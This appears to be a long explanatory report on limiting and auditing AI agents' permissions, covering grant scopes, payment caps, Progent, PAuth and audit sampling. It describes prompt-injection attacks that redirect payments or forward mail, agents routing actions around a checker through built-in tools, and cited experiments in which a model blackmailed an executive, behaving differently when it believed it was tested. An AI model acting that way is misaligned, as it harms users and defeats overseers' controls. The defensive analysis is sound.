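In some frauds, the victim has better evidence than the log contains. If a principal uses an agent to email false invoices to strangers, each recipient has a copy of the message but may not know who was behind it. If recipients could search the grant log and it held verified identities, they might be able to trace the agent to its principal. But the log would help only after they had recognised the fraud from the email, and a principal who plans to defraud people has good reason to register under someone else's name.

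### Two agents and an information barrier

Harm can also arise when no single act is wrong. Many investment banks trade shares and also advise companies on takeovers. The advisers learn of a takeover before the public does, so the banks keep an information barrier between the advisers and the traders.

Janssen imagines two agents at such an organisation. Agent A is allowed to read a deal room, a store of confidential files about planned transactions. Agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. If A reads a file and B sends the traders a message that draws on it, the barrier has failed even though both agents acted within their permissions.

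An access check covers one agent, one resource and one act at a time. One check confirms that agent A may open the file, and another confirms that agent B may send its message. Neither can show whether the message's contents came from the file.

Some rules can't be enforced by checking each act alone but can still be judged from one history. The bank enforces the invoice agent's €5,000 ceiling by checking each payment separately, but to enforce a rule against paying any bill twice, it would have to remember earlier payments and know which bill each one was for. One complete history of payments is enough to decide whether the agent kept either rule. Computer scientists call such a rule a trace property, where a trace is the record of one execution of a system.

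A strict information barrier is different. It requires that the confidential files make no difference to what the traders receive, and "no difference" is a comparison between what happened and what would have happened with other files. For an execution *e*, let *c*(*e*) be the confidential material, *o*(*e*) everything else that the agents receive, and *m*(*e*) the messages to the trading desk. The barrier holds if, for every two possible executions *e* and *e*′,

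*o*(*e*) = *o*(*e*′) implies *m*(*e*) = *m*(*e*′),

even when *c*(*e*) and *c*(*e*′) differ. This condition is called noninterference. A condition on a set of executions, as opposed to a single one, is a hyperproperty, a term that Janssen takes from work by Clarkson and Schneider.

In an invented example, the bank is handling the takeover of a company called Orvane. In *e*₁, the file records that Orvane's board has accepted the bid. In *e*₂, it records that the talks have collapsed. The public news is the same in both. If agent B tells the traders to buy Orvane shares in *e*₁ but sends nothing in *e*₂, the barrier has failed, because only the file can explain the difference.

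Someone who sees only *e*₁ can't reach this conclusion. She sees A read a file and B recommend a share, but B might have based the recommendation on the public news and would then have sent the same message whatever the file said. Under the formula, a single execution can never break the condition on its own.

The bank can't go back to Tuesday and change the file. It could run copies of the agents on two versions of the file and compare the messages, but a language model may answer differently on two runs even when nothing has changed. The bank would therefore have to run each version many times and compare how often B recommends Orvane. This test can show that the agents tend to leak, but not that they leaked on Tuesday.

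A bank can also replace the strict rule with a practical one that bars messages to the traders from containing material derived from the deal room. Janssen points out that the bank can check compliance with this rule from a single history, provided that the record also traces where the information came from.

The grant log is of some use before any information leaks. If it shows that A may write to a shared notes folder and B may read it, a careful reader could spot the route from the deal room to the traders and close it, even though each grant looks reasonable alone. This gets harder with more agents. With 50 agents there are 2,450 possible sender-receiver pairs, and information can also pass through several agents. Most of these routes will never carry anything confidential, and the log doesn't show which ones did.

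In the Orvane case, the people harmed are outside the bank's two teams. If the traders buy shares because of the file, they may push up the price before the bidder announces its offer, and the bidder may have to pay more. A shareholder who sells at €20 the day before a €26 bid misses out on €6 a share, though she might have sold that day anyway.

She has no reason to suspect a leak and no right to see the bank's grant log. The bidder is the bank's client, so it may notice the rising price and demand an explanation. Even if the bank showed it the log entries for the agent that reads deal files and the agent that writes to traders, the bidder would still not know whether the information had passed between them.

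## How much harm would narrower permissions prevent?

The bank paid Norvik Print Service and Delmont Trading because grant G-118 lets the invoice agent pay any supplier. If the grant had allowed payments only to a list of the firm's real suppliers, the bank would have refused both. It would still have paid Harlan Paper twice, because that supplier would have been on the list. The benefit of narrower permissions depends on how closely a firm can fit them to the agent's job.

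Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the principle that each component of a system should have the rights its job requires and no others. Least privilege therefore means that *E* = *N*, where *E* is the set of actions the enforced scope allows and *N* is the set the job needs.

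*N* changes as the agent works. The €4,180 payment for invoice 2071 belongs to *N* only until the agent makes it. G-118 stays the same for 90 days, so it can't match *N* the whole time.

A job may also have more than one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Google often lists several scopes for an operation, any of which is enough, and leaves the choice to the developer. If neither of two sufficient scopes includes the other, neither is the least. MiniScope, a system that works out permissions for an agent's plan and asks the user to approve them, scores permissions and looks for the set with the lowest score. Its answer therefore depends on how someone chose to score them.

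Unneeded permissions are common. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites Dimova and colleagues' finding that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request scopes they don't need. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to agents, and confirmed excess privileges in 6,590 of them. Constraining these skills reduced the excess actions they triggered by about 89%, and legitimate tasks still worked.

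### Ways to narrow a grant

Microsoft recommends limiting an agent's access by resource (such as one workspace), by data (such as one sensitivity label) and by operation (such as reading or exporting). It also suggests giving the agent a small permanent role and widening its access only while a particular job requires it. The wider access should have an end date, because temporary access without one becomes permanent in practice.

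*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes that the system check conditions whenever an agent uses a permission. For example, an employee might let an email agent read her mailbox only while the agent is inside the company's network. The scope should also shrink each time one agent passes work to another.

For payments, the most useful limits are on the payee, the amount of each payment, the number of payments and the total. OAuth Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) can already express a particular payee and amount.

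Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, doubt that permissions naming an exact payee and amount are enough for agents. Every call would need its own permission, so the user would end up confirming each step. The amount also isn't always known when the user gives permission. If she wants to transfer a quarter of her balance at one bank to another, nobody knows the sum until the first bank reports the balance. This second objection is weaker for bills, because an invoice states the amount before payment.

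Something also has to check each action against the limits before it happens. The invoice agent's bank does this itself. For tools that don't, a firm can put a separate checker between the agent and the tool. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes one called the Open Agent Passport:

1. The agent's software holds each tool call before it runs.
2. The checker reads a signed credential that lists the agent's capabilities and limits. It refuses the call if the credential is suspended or doesn't cover that kind of action.
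3. It compares the details of the call, such as the payee and amount, with the limits.
4. It allows or refuses the call and signs a record of the decision. If the checker is unavailable, the agent's software refuses the call.

The online version took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, excluding network time. For 3,000 payments over 90 days, that adds up to less than three minutes, so delay is hardly a reason to avoid such checks.

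A checker cannot stop actions that bypass it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a similar checker with two agent programs that kept their built-in tools for running commands and using files and the web. The model took the sensitive action through those tools and never called the checker.

### Narrowing the invoice grant

The firm could start by attaching a list of its 40 suppliers and their account numbers to G-118. In theory, 3,000 payments could still total up to €15 million, but the money could go only to businesses the firm knows and can ask for a refund.

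The list needs account numbers because a thief can open an account under a name like Harlan Paper's. The agent must also be unable to edit the list, or a forged email announcing Harlan Paper's "new bank details" could trick it into adding the thief's account. Someone also has to keep the list up to date, which Salesforce failed to do with its trusted domains in the ForcedLeak case.

Kodathala tested a checker with a list of known payees on the banking tasks in *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent works on an ordinary task and reads material containing a hostile instruction. The checker blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. No attack had succeeded against either of the two models without the list, so the test shows more clearly how the list hinders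 ordinary work than how it prevents harm. The percentages are rough because each condition had only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks.

The firm would have the same trouble each time it used a new supplier. If that happens twice a month, the head of accounts can approve the additions herself.

Next, the firm could add a cap of €200,000 a month. The agent could then spend at most €600,000 in July, August and September, or 4% of the original €15 million. To enforce the cap, the bank has to keep a running total, which not every checker does. The sample credential in Uchibeke's design includes a daily cap of $25,000, but the checker evaluates each call independently. Uchibeke concedes that many small transfers could together exceed a total limit, and a draft of the next version keeps running totals.

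A cap works best when it is close to normal spending. If the firm's genuine bills come to €180,000 a month and the cap is €200,000, an agent that pays them all can lose only the remaining €20,000. A larger loss would leave some bills unpaid, and the suppliers would soon complain. But a faulty agent could use up the cap early in the month and block genuine payments.

The narrowest version is an argument-bound grant, which fixes the details of an action as well as its type. The firm would issue a separate grant for each bill, naming the payee, the amount and a hash of the invoice file, and the bank would accept each grant only once. Someone who stole the token for Harlan Paper's bill could use it only to pay Harlan Paper.

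The hash shows which file the grant refers to, but it doesn't show that the firm owes the money. Suppose Harlan Paper sends invoice 2071 again with the word "reminder" at the top. The new file has a different hash, so a careless approval would create a second valid grant for the same bill. The head of accounts would catch this if she compared each bill with the firm's earlier payments, but she would have to do so about 33 times a day. At half a minute each, the checks would take 25 hours over the 90 days. A program could issue the grants instead, but it would also accept the reminder if it accepted every invoice from a listed supplier.

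The table compares the four versions, each of which keeps the earlier limits.

| Grant | Most the agent can spend in 90 days | Second payment to Harlan Paper | Norvik and Delmont | Tarn Consulting's 40 invoices | Entries in the grant log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any supplier, up to €5,000 per payment | €15 million over 3,000 payments | paid | paid | paid | 1 |
| Only 40 listed suppliers | €15 million, to listed accounts | paid | refused | paid if the owner lists Tarn | 1, plus changes to the list |
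| Cap of €200,000 a month | €600,000 | paid unless the cap has run out | refused | paid if the owner lists Tarn and the cap has room | 1, plus changes to the list |
| One grant per bill | the total of the approved bills, up to €600,000 | refused if the approver notices the duplicate | refused | paid if the owner approves them and the cap has room | 3,000 |

No version reliably stops the owner from paying his brother's company. Tarn's invoices, €196,000 in all, would even fit under a single month's cap.

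If each bill has its own grant, the grant log loses its two main advantages over payment records, brevity and privacy, and still shows only what the agent was allowed to pay.

### Permissions derived from the task

Writing narrow permissions by hand for every task would take too long, so some research systems derive them from the user's request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Progent*. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

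1. A language model reads the request and writes a rule that lets the agent search for that email and do nothing else.
2. The to-do list asks for a summary of the user's recent emails on Slack. The model proposes new rules for reading mail and posting to Slack.
3. An SMT solver, a program that answers logical questions by proof, finds that the new rules allow more than the old ones. They take effect only after approval.
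4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the posting rule to messages to that name. The solver confirms that this only removes permissions, so the change takes effect automatically.
5. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

The planted text might also lead the model to propose a rule that allows the forwarding. The solver would classify that rule as an expansion, and whoever approves expansions could refuse it.

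In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose PAuth, a system in which each service works out for itself which calls a task implies. Suppose a user wants to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. Chase's server turns the request into a rule requiring the payment to go to Citi and equal a quarter of the balance Citi reports. Citi signs the balance so that the agent can't change it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but requires the user's approval for one of $101. PAuth reduces privacy because every service receives the text of the whole task.

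Neither system can narrow permissions much for a task such as "pay the bills in the invoice mailbox", because it names no payee or amount. The agent has to find both in emails, which anyone can send. PAuth would treat the task as incomplete and ask the user about the payments.

The firm could instead tell the agent to pay only the bills that the firm's purchasing system has approved. The purchasing system would sign each payee and amount, and the bank would check each payment against the signed details. Norvik's invoice would fail because nobody ordered anything from Norvik. But the bank would still pay any bill that the purchasing system approved by mistake.

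### What the tests found

The table gives results for four systems. "Harm" is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieved their goal, except for PAuth, where it is the share of unneeded calls that went through without the user being asked.

| System and test | Harm without the limits | Harm with the limits | Ordinary tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | about as many as before | 6% of rule changes need approval |
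| Progent, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% | about as many as before | not reported separately |
| PAuth, 100 tasks and 634 unneeded calls | no overall figure | 0% | without a question: 71 of 100 as first written, all 100 once fully specified | $0.002 to $0.038 per task on average |
| aiAuthZ, AgentDojo banking | 0% | 0% | 80%, down from 100% | a new payee blocked |
| Open Agent Passport, public contest | 74.6% | 0% | not measured | 53 ms per decision |

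Progent's results assume a user who approves every expansion of the agent's permissions. Under that assumption the solver can't stop anything, so the fall in the attack success rate to 1.0% comes from the rules the language model wrote. When a careful person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Shi and colleagues also planted text aimed at the model that writes the rules, which raised the success rate only slightly.

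These tests mostly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With the later Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% succeeded with it. The limits therefore prevent fewer attacks on this benchmark with newer models, though an attacker who writes better instructions might still succeed.

The AgentDojo results also support limiting the details of an action. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a filter that either gives the agent a whole tool or removes it. With the filter, more attacks got through and the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks.

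PAuth's perfect score is less informative than it looks. Sharma and colleagues made the 634 calls themselves, by changing amounts and payees, adding tools or skipping conditions, so PAuth wasn't tested against an attacker trying to get around it. They also counted asking the user as blocking the call, although the user might give the wrong answer. The 29 original tasks that led to questions were vague or told the agent to follow instructions in a file, much as the invoice agent follows instructions in its mailbox.

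The contest result overstates the benefit of the Open Agent Passport. Participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. Under a loose policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded, and under the strictest policy none of 879 did. But the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, so it couldn't have made a legitimate payment either. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the Passport.

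The choice of limits seems to matter more than the software that enforces them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared its system with a version of Progent that used handwritten rules. Neither system let an attack succeed. Under attack, their agents completed similar shares of tasks, about 59% and 60% in banking and 87% and 89% in office work. Kodathala likewise notes that any strict checker with the same list of payees would have blocked the same calls.

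Attack tests can also miss permissions that are open but unused. If an agent ignores a planted instruction, the test records no harm, even if the checker would have allowed the requested action. The Ajar study by Sharma and colleagues therefore tests the checker on actions that the agent never proposed. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must raise a standing order for rent to 1,200, while a planted instruction is to redirect another standing order to the attacker's account. Both actions use the same tool, so a checker that looks only at the tool's name has to allow both or refuse both.

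Ajar weights each unneeded action *c* by its possible harm, *w*(*c*). A read that affects nobody else has a weight of 1, and an irreversible payment has a weight of 27. The score for a checker is

(sum of *w*(*c*) over the unneeded actions it allows) / (sum of *w*(*c*) over all unneeded actions offered).

Suppose the unneeded actions are nine harmless reads, with a combined weight of 9, and one payment to a stranger, with a weight of 27. A checker's score is the share of the total weight it allows, so a lower score is better. A checker that blocks all the reads but allows the payment scores 27/36, or 75%. One that blocks only the payment scores 9/36, or 25%, even though it blocks one action instead of nine.

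The study applied this measure to five systems, including Progent, Anthropic's Claude Code in its automatic mode, and CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program so that text the agent reads later can't change the plan. The systems left very different amounts of privilege open. Two had scores less than 0.009 apart, but the tighter one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks, so tight limits don't have to make an agent less useful. However, one system was tight partly because it refused actions that should have been allowed for the tasks. Scores also changed when a different model made the decisions and when the researchers repeated the same questions.

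These tests concern actions that the task doesn't need, and most concern attacks. They don't measure the share of all harm by agents that narrower permissions would prevent, because that also depends on how often agents do harm with permissions they need.

### What narrow permissions don't stop

A token that could only manage web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the agent's task didn't involve deleting storage. But even with the narrowest permission that lets it do its job, an agent that has to delete records can delete the wrong ones. Uchibeke says the Open Agent Passport doesn't defend against actions that are within the authorized scope but have unintended effects.

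In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, a rule that let the agent Alex write only to colleagues would have stopped it from sending blueprints to a rival or a message to Kyle Johnson's wife. It wouldn't have stopped Alex from blackmailing Johnson, who was a colleague.

Narrow permissions can also lead people to grant broad ones. Of PAuth's 100 tasks, 44 need at least three tool calls and 26 need at least five. A user who had to approve each call would often be checking intermediate figures she had never seen. Sharma and colleagues expect such users to turn on automatic approval, much as Matt Robb chose "Always" for his Marketplace messages.

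*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives an example in which an agent asks for permission to search a user's files for pricing data. The user, tired of prompts, agrees. The permission remains after the job is done, and the agent later uses it in a data theft. The system can't distinguish the later search from the first, because both use the same tool under the same valid permission.

A grant that could limit an agent to a purpose, such as reading mail to arrange meetings, would help. Tschantz, Datta and Wing argued in 2012 that whether an act serves a purpose depends on the plan it is part of, so nobody can tell the purpose from a single act. An assistant arranging a meeting with Johnson might open the same emails as an agent looking for something to use against him, and the mail system would receive identical requests.

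A checker can test for facts that usually go with a purpose, such as an open meeting request or an order that matches a bill. These checks make misuse harder but don't rule it out, since an agent could open an email to arrange a real meeting and then use what it learned for blackmail. Kodathala acknowledges that aiAuthZ checks only the role and details of a request, not the intention behind it.

Limits on single actions also miss harm that comes from combining permitted actions. Microsoft warns that an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and code may look low-risk in each system, but its combined access lets it do things that nobody authorised as a whole. A cap on total payments prevents a large loss made up of many small ones, but it doesn't prevent a leak from an investment bank's deal room to its traders.

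### What a cap can guarantee

The main argument for narrower permissions is that a cap limits the loss without the bank needing to know whether a payment is a mistake, a theft or a fraud by the owner. If a grant allows at most *n* payments of up to *c* each, and at most *T* a month for *m* months, the agent can't spend more than the smaller of *nc* and *mT*. For the capped invoice grant, with 3,000 payments, *nc* is €15 million and *mT* is €600,000, so the agent can spend at most €600,000.

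The cap also makes the grant log more informative. If the bank enforced the cap, a reader can tell from the log entry, without seeing any payment records, that the agent has spent at most €600,000 under this grant. She still can't tell whether the agent misused any of the money.

Narrow grants also make broad ones easier to notice. If a firm limits 19 of its 20 payment agents to a supplier list and a spending cap, the one that can pay anybody stands out.

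For the invoice agent, the supplier list and the monthly cap are probably the best compromise. Together they block payments to anyone not on the list and reduce the largest possible loss by 96%, and the head of accounts has to make a couple of decisions a month. But if the agent pays 200 bills twice, the supplier list stops none of the duplicate payments, and the cap stops only those attempted after it has been reached.

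## Which actions should be recorded if not all of them are?

The firm needs records of the payments themselves to find the duplicates that a supplier list and a monthly cap don't stop. Keeping all 3,000 would take work and expose its business dealings, but if it keeps only some, how it chooses them determines which harms it can find.

### Why even a noisy signal has value

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) worked out when extra information about hidden conduct is worth having. In his model, a principal hires a worker but can't observe the worker's effort, so the principal bases pay on the result, which depends on both effort and luck. Holmstrom asked whether a further signal would allow a contract better for both of them.

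One of his examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The machine can also fail because of a part outside his control. If the owner can find out which part failed, she can pay him more when that part was outside his control. He then bears less of the risk and still has a reason to work carefully.

Let *a* be the worker's conduct, *x* the result and *y* the extra signal. The signal is uninformative if the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two factors,

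*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*, *a*),

because conduct then appears only in the second factor, which doesn't contain *y*. Someone who already knows the result learns nothing more about conduct from such a signal. Holmstrom proved that a free signal is valuable if and only if it is informative, however noisy it is. Roughly, the principal can raise pay slightly after signals that good work makes more likely and lower it slightly after the others. If the changes are small enough, they add almost no risk but still reward good work.

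The log entry for G-118 fails this test because it is the same however the agent behaves. A payment record passes because some records, such as a second payment for invoice 2071, are more likely when the agent is making mistakes.

Holmstrom also considered letting the principal collect less information, by investigating only after a bad result or by deciding at random whether to investigate. Both still give an informative signal. But the firm can investigate July's payments in September only if they were recorded in July.

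Economists call this result the informativeness principle, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* says they consider it the most robust result on moral hazard. But the principle doesn't show how much a signal is worth or account for the cost of collecting one. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb found that the gains from a more precise signal fall towards zero as the conflict of interest between principal and worker weakens. The principle is therefore a reason to keep some records of conduct, but not all of them.

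### Fixed triggers

A fixed trigger is a rule for recording every action of a certain kind. A firm might record irreversible actions, payments above a set amount, or first dealings with a recipient.

A trigger on irreversible actions suits an agent that does many different things. For a coding agent, it could skip thousands of file reads and still record the request that deleted PocketOS's database. But someone has to list the irreversible actions in advance. That list probably would not have covered Muse's message containing Matt Robb's address, because answering a buyer is ordinary. The trigger doesn't help with the invoice agent either. Bank payments are generally hard to reverse, so it would select all 3,000.

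A trigger on large amounts produces far fewer records. Suppose the firm records every payment of €4,500 or more. If its genuine bills total €540,000 over the 90 days, at most 120 of them can be that large. The trigger would catch the forged Norvik invoice (€4,800), the thief's payment to Delmont Trading (€4,950) and all 40 payments to Tarn Consulting (€4,900 each), but it would miss the second payment to Harlan Paper (€4,180).

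Anyone who knows the threshold can stay below it. Banks must report large cash deposits, so people who want to avoid a report split the money into smaller deposits. The forger behind Norvik could likewise send two invoices for €2,400. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) raises the same concern about databases, where an attacker can stay hidden by opening only a few records. The firm could add up each payee's payments over a month, but then a forger could invent several payees.

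A trigger on first-time payees would catch payments on forged invoices. The firm takes on about two new suppliers a month, so legitimate payments would produce only about six records in 90 days. The trigger selects every forged payment if the forger uses a new account for each invoice, but only the first if he reuses an account. That one record is enough if the clerk recognises the forgery. The trigger will never select a duplicate payment to Harlan Paper, because the firm has paid that supplier before.

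To catch duplicates, the firm could record any payment with the same payee and invoice number as an earlier one. The system would then have to store some information about every payment, including those it doesn't record in full.

### Random sampling

The firm could instead record each payment with a fixed probability *p*. The clerk who reads a harmful payment's record recognises the problem with probability *q*. She then discovers any particular harmful payment with probability *pq*. If there are *m* of them and the chances are independent, the chance that she finds at least one is

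1 − (1 − *pq*)ᵐ.

| Harmful payments | *p* = 5%, *q* = 1 | *p* = 5%, *q* = 0.5 | *p* = 26%, *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 26% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 95% |
| 40 | 87% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

A 5% sample produces about 150 records in 90 days, and a 26% sample about 780. Sampling is therefore an efficient way to find a recurring fault but a poor way to find a single large theft. The firm would have to record 95% of payments to have a 95% chance of finding one harmful payment.

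Random sampling is more likely to catch a theft if it is split into several payments, at least when the clerk can recognise the parts as fraudulent. If a firm samples 5% of invoices (*p* = 5%) and the clerk recognises every forgery in the sample (*q* = 1), a forger who sends one invoice for €4,800 has a 5% chance of being caught. If he sends ten invoices for €480 to stay under a threshold, the chance rises to 40%. Combining an amount trigger with a random sample makes both large and split payments riskier for him.

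The formula overstates the chance of detection if the clerk's failures are correlated. Suppose *q* is 0.5 because there is an even chance that she knows the forger's trick. If she doesn't know it, she will miss every forged invoice, however many she reads, so the overall chance of finding at least one can't exceed 50%. The table gives 99.4% for 200 harmful payments.

Duplicates are also hard to spot because neither payment looks wrong alone. If the clerk has a full list of the bills the firm has paid, one sampled record is enough to find a duplicate. If she has only the 5% sample, she needs both payments in it, and the chance of that is 0.25% for each pair. With 200 pairs, she has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one complete pair.

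Random sampling lets the firm estimate how often things go wrong. If the clerk finds ten duplicates among 150 sampled payments, the best estimate of the duplicate rate is 6.7%, with a plausible range of about 4% to 12%. Records chosen by a trigger can't give an estimate for all payments, because they cover only one kind. The random draw must be unpredictable, because if the agent or a thief can tell which payments the system will record, they can misuse the others.

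### Departures from usual behaviour

A program can also learn the agent's usual pattern from past records, including when it works, whom it pays and how much, and then record any action that doesn't fit. If the invoice agent normally pays bills during office hours, the payment to Delmont Trading at 03:20 would stand out. This method can catch harms that nobody thought to list in advance.

A program that records only unusual actions misses harms that look normal. The second payment to Harlan Paper went to a regular supplier at 10:40 in the morning, for an amount the firm had paid before. If the agent has been paying bills twice since 1 July, the program may classify double payments as normal.

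An AI agent's usual behaviour can also change for innocent reasons. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out that when people extend agents with skills, one skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. A firm that switches to a new model may therefore get many alarms without any misuse.

When harm is rare, most alarms are false even if the program is fairly accurate. Suppose ten of the 3,000 payments are harmful, and the program flags 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the rest. It will flag nine harmful payments and about 60 harmless ones, so only about 13% of its alarms will be right.

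The table shows which of the invented payments a system would record under each method. It does not show whether someone reading the record would see what was wrong with a payment.

| Payment | €4,500 or more | First payment to this payee | 5% random sample | Unusual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harlan Paper, second payment | no | no | 5% chance | probably not |
| Norvik, forged invoice | yes | yes | 5% chance | perhaps, as a new payee |
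| Delmont, stolen token | yes | yes | 5% chance | probably, because of the hour |
| Tarn, 40 invoices | all 40 | only the first | 87% chance of at least one | perhaps at first, until Tarn becomes a regular payee |

The firm could record every payment of €4,500 or more, every first payment to a new payee and a random 5% of the rest. For the genuine bills, this would produce at most about 270 records, or 9% of the payments.

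### How hospitals look for misuse of patient records

Hospitals have long dealt with misuse within granted scope. Many employees are allowed to open almost any patient's record, because permissions that are too narrow could delay treatment. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) adds that residents and medical students can change departments every week, so detailed permissions would soon be out of date. Hospitals therefore tend to allow access, log it and look for misuse afterwards.

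Many audits of health records use fixed triggers. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that combines personnel data with activity in the records system to find employees who open the records of co-workers, relatives, neighbours or prominent people. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (Hedda, Malin and colleagues, 2018) notes that such rules seem logical but that researchers have done little to test whether they find inappropriate access.

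Alerts can overwhelm the staff who review them. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Yan and colleagues counted around 1.8 million accesses on a working day, which set off more than 30,000 alerts. That is under 2% of the accesses but far more than the privacy officials could check.

Fabbri and LeFevre tried the opposite approach. Instead of describing suspicious accesses, they looked for the reasons behind legitimate ones, which a hospital has often already stored for other purposes. Their system works roughly like this:

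1. It takes an entry from the access log, such as Dr. Dave opening Alice's record.
2. It searches the hospital's other data for a link between the two, such as an appointment.
3. If it finds one, it marks the access as explained and produces a sentence that Alice can read: she had an appointment with Dr. Dave.
4. It leaves the unexplained accesses for someone to review.

They tested this on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, covering about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. The data also included about 51,000 appointments, 76,000 documents and 242,000 medication orders.

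In Fabbri and LeFevre's study, a few handwritten rules explained 90% of employees' accesses to patient records. However, most of these were repeat accesses, which counted as explained because the same employee had opened the same record before. For an employee's first access to a patient's record, the rules about appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11%. An appointment usually names the doctor but not the nurses who work with her, so it can't explain why those nurses opened the record.

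The hospital had no list of who worked with whom, so the researchers inferred one from the log. Two employees who open the same patients' records probably work together, especially if few others open those records. Each record that *n* people opened therefore added 1/*n*² to the strength of the link between any two of them. A clustering program then sorted the employees into groups. One group clearly belonged to the cancer centre. Another, in psychiatric care, included medical students on rotation there that week.

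With these groups, the system explained over 94% of the accesses on the seventh day. A looser definition of a group explains more accesses but makes each explanation less informative. Treating the whole hospital as one group explained 81% of that day's first accesses, but the explanation would have covered any employee who opened the record of a patient with an appointment.

To measure how often the system explained accesses wrongly, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses. With the groups they preferred, over 90% of the first accesses that the system explained were real. However, the fakes paired employees with patients at random, which is not how real snoops choose. If a nurse looked up a colleague from her own ward, the records could easily contain an innocent explanation.

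The unexplained remainder is also large, since six per cent of 4.5 million weekly accesses is about 270,000. A follow-up paper, *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2012), added patients' diagnoses as another source of explanations.

Other researchers have looked for unusual behaviour. In *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access*, Boxwala, Kim and colleagues (2011) used two months of access logs and other organisational data to extract 26 features that might point to improper access. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) reviews a 2014 method by Menon and colleagues that compared each employee with similar ones. The method showed promise but relied on past data from a single site and left out details such as the time of day.

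The invoice firm could use explanations too. A payment would count as explained if the firm had ordered the goods, received them and not yet paid for them. The payments to Norvik and Delmont would have no matching order. The second payment to Harlan Paper would fail only the last condition, because the firm had ordered the paper but had already paid for it. The owner could make the payments on Tarn's invoices appear explained by entering false orders.

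### What happens after a warning

A later study, *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022), tested email warnings at a large academic medical centre whose monitoring system flagged 444 employees for unauthorized access between January and July 2018. The centre emailed 219 of them on the night of the access to say that it had identified them and that such access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

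Four of the warned employees (2%) accessed records improperly again, compared with 90 of the others (40%). The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the warning alone seems to have made the difference, though the employees may well have expected a punishment. Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomized but also write that the choice of whom to warn was random. One of the three authors works for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The study can't show how many improper accesses the system never flagged.

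The unwarned employees committed 326 further violations, and 313 of these involved the same patient as before. A system that accepts an earlier access as the explanation for a later one would have passed all 313, so it would have had to catch these employees the first time.

### Whom a penalty deters

The warnings worked because hospital staff can worry about their jobs. The usual theory of deterrence also assumes that an offender weighs the gain against the risk. If a fraud brings in *G*, the chance of getting caught is *pq* and the penalty is *F*, the fraud stops paying once

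*pq* · *F* > *G*.

If 5% of actions are sampled and the clerk recognises half of the forgeries in the sample, the chance of catching any given forgery, *pq*, is 2.5%. To deter a €4,800 fraud, the penalty, including any money the offender has to return, must then exceed €192,000, or 40 times the gain.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applies a condition of the same form to people who make false claims to get benefits or loans. It mentions Chinese export-control fines of five to ten times the illicit turnover. With a tenfold fine, the chance of discovery would have to be above 10%, four times what the invoice firm achieves. Holmstrom observed that even a tiny chance of inspection is enough if inspections are precise and penalties can be high. But the forger behind Norvik may not have €192,000, and the firm may never find out who he is.

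An AI agent has no money to lose, so a penalty can work only through people. The owner who pays his brother's company is the easiest to deter, because he could lose his reputation or his business and perhaps go to prison, but someone else would have to read the records. A fine has no direct effect on an agent that pays a bill twice by mistake, though it might lead a software company to test its invoice agent more carefully. It might also lead the operator of a vending machine to replace an agent that refuses refunds.

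It is less clear whether a model would act differently if it knew someone might check its actions. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive less often when it concluded that it was being tested, but that isn't evidence that a penalty would deter it. Robb's experience is also discouraging, since Muse kept giving out his address after he told it to stop.

When an agent makes mistakes, checking is useful mainly because it lets the firm correct the fault. On average, the agent makes 1/*pq* duplicates by the time the clerk finds one. With a 5% sample and perfect recognition, that is 20 duplicates. If the agent makes 200 at an even pace over 90 days, she finds one after about nine days on average, and a prompt repair would prevent most of the other 180.

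### Dividing a few inspections among many payments

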